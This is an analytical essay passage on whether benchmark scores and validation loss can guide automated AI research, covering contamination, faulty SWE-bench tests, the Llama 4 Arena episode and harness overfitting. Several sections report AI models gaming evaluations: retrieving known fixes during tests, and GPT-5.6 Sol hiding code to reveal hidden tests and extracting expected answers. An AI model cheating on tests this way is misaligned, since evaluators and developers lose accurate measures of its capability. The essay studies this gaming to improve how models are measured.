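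The data must stay fixed too. When Karpathy switched to a new training dataset in March 2026, validation loss fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte. He noted in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that the figures were not comparable, because the validation text had changed along with the training text. He knew from the CORE score and the training time, not from the loss, that the new dataset was much better. If the validation set came from the same source as the training data, an agent allowed to choose its data could lower its loss just by choosing text that is easier to predict.

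Even when nobody has gamed it, loss on fixed data doesn't determine how well a model performs on tasks. For his next record, Karpathy added the agent's 20 changes and then shortened the training until the loss nearly matched that of the previous record, at 0.71808 compared with 0.71854. The average CORE score still rose from 0.2571 to 0.2690. He could have shortened the training further and still beaten GPT-2, but he wanted the loss to stay below that of the old record because loss varies less from run to run than CORE does.

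Here, task performance improved more than expected from the loss. A change could just as well lower the loss by improving predictions of text that no task depends on, as happened to some extent with the tokenizers Schaeffer and Koyejo studied.

Developers would like to use small models to predict how a large one will do on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. A developer therefore often can't predict the effect on a task from the loss of smaller models. Lower loss may still be useful in the remaining cases, since performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model reaches a certain size and then improves.

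An agent's gain therefore carries over only if a lower loss in the small model leads to a lower loss in the large one, and that lower loss leads to better performance on tasks. There is better evidence for the first step than for the second, at least for modest increases in size. Validation loss is probably a good way to choose between two similar recipes trained on the same data, which is most of what agents do in Karpathy's loop. It is much less reliable when the recipes differ in their data or tokenizer.

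### What a full-size check costs

Karpathy could check his agent's work because his full-size model was cheap to train. A two-hour run on eight H100s costs about $48, according to the nanochat guide, so testing 20 changes separately at that size would cost less than $1,000. Errors at this scale can show up within a day.

According to the same guide, the run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. If a company's largest model takes 10²⁶, which is 2.5 million times as many, a single run would cost $120 million at the same price per operation. The company cannot repeat such a run to find out which of 20 changes helped less than expected.

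It can test on intermediate sizes. Karpathy expects the large laboratories to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", as Kahn quotes him. How many such checks a company can afford follows from the way that cost grows. If developers give a model training text in proportion to its number of parameters, as nanochat does by default, then

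computation ∝ parameters × tokens ∝ parameters²

A model a tenth of the full size therefore needs a hundredth of the computation, and one a third of the size needs a ninth. With a testing budget equal to one full-size run, the company could choose any row of this table.

| Size of the test model | Number of runs the budget allows | Cost of testing 20 changes separately |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1 | 20 full-size runs |
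| One third | 9 | 2.2 full-size runs |
| One tenth | 100 | 0.2 full-size runs |

Given these figures, a company would probably test changes separately at a tenth of the full model's size and in combination at larger sizes. It would then have good evidence about each change up to a tenth of full size. An error that appears only at larger sizes would show up in a model with many other changes, months after the agent proposed the change that caused it.

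Testing a change at several small sizes can give an earlier warning that its gain shrinks as models grow. A company that measured a new optimizer at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 billion parameters would see the advantage shrinking and could expect less of it in a larger model. The rules of nanochat require any change to work at every depth, and Karpathy replaced his fixed batch size with a formula that depends on depth. Testing at several sizes works best for gains that fade smoothly, and it gives little protection against a problem that appears suddenly above the largest size tested.

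Researchers also skip checks that they could run. In their last phase, Safdar and Saadeldin moved to ImageNet, where the agent's best change raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% after 100 passes through the data. They had run a full 300-pass validation for the starting model but decided against one for the improved model, because it would have taken another week of H100 time to confirm a gain of 0.26 points. The decision was reasonable for a study of the agent's behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to most small gains that agents produce, so a company that adopts hundreds of them may never test most of them individually at full size.

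Testing each candidate for longer would catch more of these errors but let the agent test fewer candidates. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave agents 20 hours of processor time to find the smallest model that met a loose quality limit. An agent could test 60 candidates with 20 minutes of training each, or 12 with 100 minutes each. The short runs found the smallest model, while the longer ones produced larger models that predicted text better.

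The claim that errors in capability research surface quickly is therefore most convincing for small models, and for speedups that engineers can time directly. A change in how a frontier model learns may get its decisive test only once per model, with no second run for comparison. Promoting methods in stages from small models to large ones also misses those that fail in small models but would help in large ones. Mixup was such a method in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, and the agent tried it again only after the researchers told it to re-tune its recipe for the larger model.

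## Can test scores be trusted once questions leak and models cheat?

Testing an agent's changes on ever larger models helps only if the tests measure skill. Most public tests of language models are on the internet, where developers also collect training data, so a model may have seen the questions during training. A model that can browse the web or inspect files may also find the answers during the test.

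### How test questions get into training data

In the simplest form of contamination, copies of the test end up in the training data. Benchmark authors publish their questions and answers, other websites repost them, and developers download much of the web to train their models. Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam and textbook questions, in its training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and large collections of documents. Anthropic couldn't tell how much this raised the score of its Claude Mythos Preview model, so it left the test out of the system card, its April 2026 report on the model.

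A paraphrased question is harder to catch. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes a problem about how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. A website might have a version in which a woman sends a three-page report to each of two clients every Monday and Thursday. The answer to both is 624, but a search for shared phrases would find almost nothing. People also build training sets by rewriting benchmark problems, and one of the PostTrainBench agents used such a set for training.

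*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes leaked test questions from task contamination, where a model has seen many problems of the same kind as those on the test. A model that has seen three arithmetic problems of one kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by following a familiar pattern. Task contamination is harmless if people want the model to solve exactly that kind of problem, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

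An automated pipeline can contaminate a model without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent tries 200 public datasets and keeps the five that raise the model's benchmark score the most. If three of the 200 contain rewritten test questions, those three will probably be among the five, because training on test questions and their answers raises a score more than most other data does.

Pipelines that generate their own training problems carry a similar risk. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its models partly through "feature deletion". An agent removes a feature from a real software project, the model has to rebuild it, and the project's tests determine the reward. If a coding benchmark uses the same project, a pipeline like this could recreate one of the benchmark's problems by chance.

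The model that an agent starts from may already have been trained on the test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those problems anyway. But leaks are a serious problem for research agents, which often start from a public base model. A training method that only helps the model recall memorized answers would look like a success.

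### Looking for leaks

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a test and remove the documents that contain them. This catches copies but misses most paraphrases, and only someone with access to the data can do it. Anthropic's filters removed the images of CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, from its training data, but most of the question-and-answer pairs it searched for were still there as text.

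Outsiders can examine the model's behaviour instead. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. The wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces them has probably seen the question. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models correctly guessed missing parts much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated ones. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove a leak.

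A review of 55 studies found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the review and concludes that evaluators can rarely rule out contamination, though it does not claim that every high score is contaminated.

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by using questions written after the model's training data ended. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after the cutoff for Mythos Preview. The model scored 97.6% on its six proof problems, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Leaked answers can't explain Mythos Preview's score, although two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models. Such an exam is useful for this purpose only for a limited time, because its problems and solutions soon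 become training data for later models.

### How much of a score survives fresh questions

The other option is a new test that closely matches the old one, like the one Recht and colleagues built for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was no harder.

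Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests they had partly memorized it. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard. Many did much worse on the new problems, which the researchers took as evidence of Goodhart's law.

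But most of the models' skill carried over to new problems. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on them and still solved more than half. The scores of the strongest models of the time barely fell. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have learned enough arithmetic not to need the memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's smaller models scored lower on the new problems but its largest did not, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one model.

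More recent checks on other tests have had similar results. Anthropic altered 100 CharXiv questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. But with only 100 questions, chance can easily move a score near 90% by 3 points, so the check could have missed slight inflation.

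*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a plain prompt rose from 89.7% to 99.3%, while the much smaller Falcon3 10B did significantly worse. The problems kept the same form, so this check can't detect task contamination.

These comparisons suggest that contamination usually inflates the score for a skill the model has to some degree. A few extra points matter little to someone asking whether a model can do arithmetic at all. But they could easily mislead a research agent, which often has to choose between two versions of a model that score only a point or two apart.

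### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark that OpenAI released on 13 August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before developers fixed it, and has to write a fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI selected the problems from an earlier set by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

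Developers soon treated the SWE-bench Verified score as a standard measure of progress. Scores rose quickly at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best one rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit OpenAI ran to find out whether the models or the test were holding scores back. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

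They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

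Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the test by a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the test "Flawed". The true figure could be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 found difficult, and an audit of failures is poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient.

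OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to coax information about it from three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems affected.

Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. The tests for one problem from Django, a web framework, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed because it recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1. A better programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed. As models solve more of the sound problems, a larger share of the unsolved ones are faulty like this.

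By a rough calculation, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the fixes would score 83.6% if the 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass without them. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have guessed the conventional name for a function in some cases and remembered the fix in others, but we can't tell which from the score.

Anthropic had an AI auditor compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorized that fix. It then removed any problem that any of the models seemed to have memorized. At the reference setting, this filter removed 8–15% of each of three SWE-bench tests and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and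 that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems.

The two companies' findings are compatible. A 13-point lead can reflect a real difference in capability even with a good deal of contamination, but a lead of one or two points on the same test may not.

### A successor with the same fault

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Others adopted it too, including the Center for AI Safety, which chose it for a public dashboard of AI progress (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

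The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming faults in 200 (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test and didn't name a replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

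Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details. This is unsurprising because both benchmarks come from the histories of real projects, where people wrote the tests to check one change. Some tests instead let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents confirmed that 200 tasks were broken, which leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the agents' count, lenient tests can explain about 30 of those passes. To pass the others, the model had to meet a requirement that the prompt had omitted, misstated or never justified.

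Even a sound test is an imperfect measure of good code. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified.

### Looking up the answer during the test

Cleaning the training data doesn't help if the model can find the answer while it works. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis for Cursor, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The model usually found the fix on the public web, but sometimes in the project's stored history, which included changes people made after the fault.

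Jain then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points, so it could evidently solve many of the problems whose answers it had been looking up.

The results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in nine programming languages, show how this can mislead someone comparing models.

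| Model | Usual environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

In the usual environment, Composer 2.5 appears to be about 3 points better than Opus 4.6, but in the sealed one it is more than 4 points worse. Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.6 in both, but its lead shrinks from about 15 points to 6.

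Some of these losses may not reflect cheating, since programmers legitimately use the web and a project's history. Cursor also sells coding models and prefers its own private benchmark. But in Jain's analysis, the score of Cursor's own model fell more than any other model's on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the analysis more credible.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make a model's capability almost impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to improve the result. On its usual agent software, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public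 model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
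| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling cheating attempts has a bias. Counting them all as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, but Jain's experiment suggests it often could have. Counting them as successes may credit the model with work it couldn't have done. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

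METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest would have been an extraordinary advance. METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This seems reasonable, but those benchmarks may also be flawed, and the trend can't be used to tell whether a particular model departs from it.

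A developer would do better to repair the tasks and run them again. But a model that finds new exploits can invalidate a repaired test, so the developer may need several rounds of repairs before it can measure anything.

### Did the field correct itself?

The SWE-bench case fits the claim that errors in capability research come to light. OpenAI found faults in a test it had helped create, published examples that others could check and stopped using the score. It then withdrew its recommendation of the successor within five months. It had a reason to act, since flawed tests could mislead its decisions about which models were safe to release. The Decoder suggests a less flattering motive for the first withdrawal, that a contaminated test can make rivals look better. Such competition could still help correct errors, because companies have a reason to look for faults in tests where they are losing.

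Better models also make faults in tests easier to find. OpenAI says its agents can now inspect prompts, tests and solutions at a scale that was previously too costly. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, argues that people can keep replacing exhausted tests if they spend more and work more cleverly. His colleague Tom Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his speed at building tests, though he is very uncertain.

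Experts reviewed SWE-bench Verified before its release but did not prevent the problem, and the first correction came eighteen months after the release. The recommended replacement came from the same kind of source and had many of the same faults.

It is also worrying that OpenAI did the first audit because progress had slowed. If models had been better at remembering fixes or finding them online, the score might have kept rising and nobody would have had that reason to investigate. The second audit is more reassuring because OpenAI did it while scores on SWE-bench Pro were rising fast.

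### What an agent would have done with the faulty score

Human developers had other evidence during those eighteen months, including private tests and their own experience with the models. A research agent given only the SWE-bench Verified score would have had no reason to distrust it.

Suppose the agent considers two changes to how it trains a coding model. The first makes the model a better programmer, so it solves 5 more of the 418 problems without a known fault. The second adds release notes and later versions of the 12 projects to the training data, and the model passes 20 more of the 82 faulty problems. The first change raises the score by 1 point and the second raises it by 4. An unlucky training run could hide a 1-point gain, so the agent might discard the first change. It would almost certainly keep the second and look for more data like it. Nothing in its log would look like cheating,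 because release notes are ordinary training data for a coding model.

An agent working around the clock could have repeated this choice many times. If each training run took ten hours, as in PostTrainBench, a single agent could have completed about 1,340 runs between the benchmark's release and its withdrawal, each building on the changes kept so far. If its developers had then switched it to SWE-bench Pro, knowing some unstated details would still have raised its score, though OpenAI found less contamination in that benchmark.

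The developers could repair some of the damage if they had saved the trained models, because scoring an old model on a sound test takes much less compute than training it again. They might then find that the first change had been worth keeping. But they would still have to redo any later work that depended on the extra data, and they would have no saved models for ideas the agent never tried because it was following the faulty score.

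## What does a narrow set of tests leave out?

Even if a developer repairs every faulty question in a benchmark, keeps the answers out of the training data and stops the model from looking them up, the score measures only how well the model handles questions of that kind. An agent that works only to raise the score has no reason to preserve abilities the questions don't require.

The AI researcher and blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark measures the simplest way of raising its score, whatever its designers intended. MMMU-Pro is meant to test whether models understand pictures, but a model can answer at least half of its questions without seeing the picture. In PostTrainBench, the best early result was a narrow win at function calling. The two leading agents at the time of the post mostly trained their small models on worked answers from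 a stronger model, and a company whose own model is the strongest can't improve it that way. shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on questions like the benchmark's until it scores 90%, then asking what it still couldn't do.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. From the votes, the site estimates a strength π for each model, such that

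probability that A beats B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

It reports these strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Users submit new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply memorize the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prompts are still an unrepresentative sample of what people ask. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, and its users are disproportionately software developers. One public sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

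When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena's site, the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the site's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

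LMArena also added the version Meta had released. It came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's account of the interview, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A Meta executive had denied in April 2025 that the company trained on test sets (Fortune, 2026). LeCun and the executive could both be right, since a developer can tune a model to please a test's judges without seeing the test.

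LeCun's account suggests that no single version of Llama 4 did best on every benchmark. An automated research agent told to maximize one of those scores would have produced one of the specialized versions. The case doesn't show whether tuning Maverick for conversation made it worse at other things. Finding out would require running both versions on the same wider set of tests.

### What a developer gains by choosing among variants

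Singh and colleagues audited the Arena using about two million votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. A company could see each variant's score and publish only the best one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

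How much this raises a score is disputed. The researchers simulated a company choosing the best of several variants, and their paper gives two estimates that are hard to reconcile. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes arrived.

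A rough calculation supports the smaller figure if the variants are identical. A model that wins about half of 3,000 contests has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical copies would, on average, score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors.

Real variants differ, though. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a small test of both identical and different variants on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the test shows how easily a model can change places in the ranking but not how much a company gains by choosing among variants.

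*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note about the simulation, accepts that choosing among different variants can raise a score but argues that this is harmless, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is the main point of disagreement. More votes will remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that exists because voters prefer the variant's answers, whether for their accuracy or their emoticons.

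LMArena goes further and says that any sizeable rise in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model. That is hard to accept given the experimental Maverick, unless a chattier style counts as a substantial improvement. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on the Arena. LMArena promised that when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes correct for luck, but not for a lasting bias among voters.

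Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of training but varied the share of the data that came from Arena conversations. The rest of the data covered mathematics, code, languages and following instructions.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
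| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts from the Arena. A language model judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed about the same or fell slightly.

LMArena replies that a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge differs from the Arena, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb there. MMLU is also a limited comparison, since chat transcripts are unlikely to teach a model much history or chemistry. Testing a different kind of open-ended writing would have been a better check. Still, the experiment shows that one respected score can rise a lot without another rising too.

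### What Meta did next

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new research unit. The unit spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods and released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta had by then admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores.

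This time Meta gave an outside firm access before the release. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on the firm's index, which combines several tests, and that only three models did better. Maverick had scored 18 at its release, though without the step-by-step reasoning that Muse Spark uses. Artificial Analysis also found that Muse Spark was unremarkable at agentic work, where a model carries out a long task with tools. Meta had named the same weakness. Results from a broad outside test that match the developer's own account of a model's weaknesses are much better evidence than second place on one leaderboard.

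Users noticed the problem with Llama 4 within days because Meta released a different model from the tuned version it had entered in the ranking. If Meta had released the tuned version, the product would have matched its ranking, and nobody would have had a discrepancy to investigate. An automated loop that optimizes for votes and releases the winning model would likewise give its developers no discrepancy to investigate.

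### Gains that stay with the practised tasks

The same pattern appears in tests that a program can score. An instruction such as "use no commas" is convenient for training because it is easy to check automatically. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called IFBench and found that models trained on a small set of such instructions did poorly on new kinds. The models had learned to follow the instructions they practised more than to follow instructions in general.

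In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi found signs of this when they optimized an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) and left the model, GPT-5.5, unchanged. Three optimization methods each had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works through a computer's command line. The researchers then tested each improved agent on those tasks and 10 new ones, with two attempts per task. Subtracting the results on the original tasks from the published totals gives the results on the new ones.

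| Agent | Successes on the 12 original tasks | Successes on the 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 |
| Optimized by GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 |
| Optimized by Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 |
| Optimized by RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 |

GEPA improved the agent on the tasks it had practised and apparently made it worse on the others. The drop of three successes could easily be chance, but overfitting is a likely explanation because GEPA expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103 by adding lessons about individual tasks, listed by name. In the experiments by Bertran, Roth and Wu, a method had to fit into 32 tokens, which left little room for such lessons.

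Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better handling of malformed tool commands. These repairs added only one success on the original tasks but four on the new ones. A developer who selected an agent by the original 12 tasks would have chosen GEPA's over Meta Harness's.

RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. This rule probably helps, but it can protect only the abilities that the tasks test. Wang and colleagues work for the company that develops RELAI-VCL. The ranking of the three methods is also very uncertain because it is based on so few tasks.

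The harness can also change how capable a model appears. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness, but 97% with one that its developer built to manage the model's context (the material it has available as it works).

Either figure would be valid. The first would be the fairer comparison with other companies' models, and the second might better indicate what the model can do with software designed for it. But a research agent allowed to edit both a model and its harness could raise a score by 37 points without improving the model, and a developer who later put that model into other software might lose most of the gain.

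### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The obvious remedy is to use many tests, which developers already do. There is good evidence that the results of different tests agree. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that is better at mathematics than other models is usually better at programming too.

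The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement to give each model a single number. Epoch AI bases the calculation on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

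Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 about 73%. The calculation starts with the published scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

Epoch AI's index doesn't require every model to take every test. If some models took an old benchmark and a newer one, and others took the newer one and a third, their overlapping results place all three on one scale. The index currently combines 41 benchmarks this way, so it can keep measuring progress after individual tests become too easy.

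Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single index summarizes models' benchmark scores well, and that scores predicted from the index closely match the real ones. The index would be a poor summary if models had very different strengths. Epoch AI then looked for patterns in what the index failed to explain, and called what it found "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

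Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single general factor and another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models.

Some of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover long periods. But research agents usually compare versions of one model made hours apart. The three models in the Arena data experiment differed only in their training mix, and the one with the best ArenaHard score did not have the best MMLU score. Small differences are also harder to measure. In *AI Cartography*, an analysis of more than 4,000 models on a public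 leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise.

### If agents optimized the whole suite

The correlations describe models that people built mostly by general means, such as more computation and better data, so they don't show that raising one score will raise the others. Tall children tend to have larger vocabularies because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but making a child taller wouldn't teach the child new words. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which someone acts on a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it.

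A rough calculation shows what could go wrong. Treat each benchmark score as the sum of a general part, which all the benchmarks share, and a specific part that belongs to one of them. If the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.68, the general part accounts for 68% of the variance in each score. Its share of the variance in the average of 41 scores is

0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.32 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.99

The average is a good guide to general capability because the parts of the scores specific to each benchmark vary independently and mostly cancel out. But an agent could raise all the specific parts together by collecting special training data for each of the 41 benchmarks. They would then no longer cancel, and the average would rise as it would after a general improvement. The Epoch index has the same weakness, although it is not a plain average.

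A broad index does offer some protection against narrower gaming. An agent that raised only one of the 41 scores would barely move the index, and that score would stand out because it would be far above the prediction. Optimizing all 41 separately also takes a lot of resources, so at some point it may be easier to make the model better in general, which is the best argument for a broad target. In the alignment experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the methods that generalized came from agents that optimized several measures of the same failure at once.

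The benchmarks, however, have to test different things. Auto-Research Arena gave its agents nine objectives, but all nine measured model quality by the same validation loss. A developer who adds objectives of that kind learns more about cost or speed, but nothing more about what the model can do.

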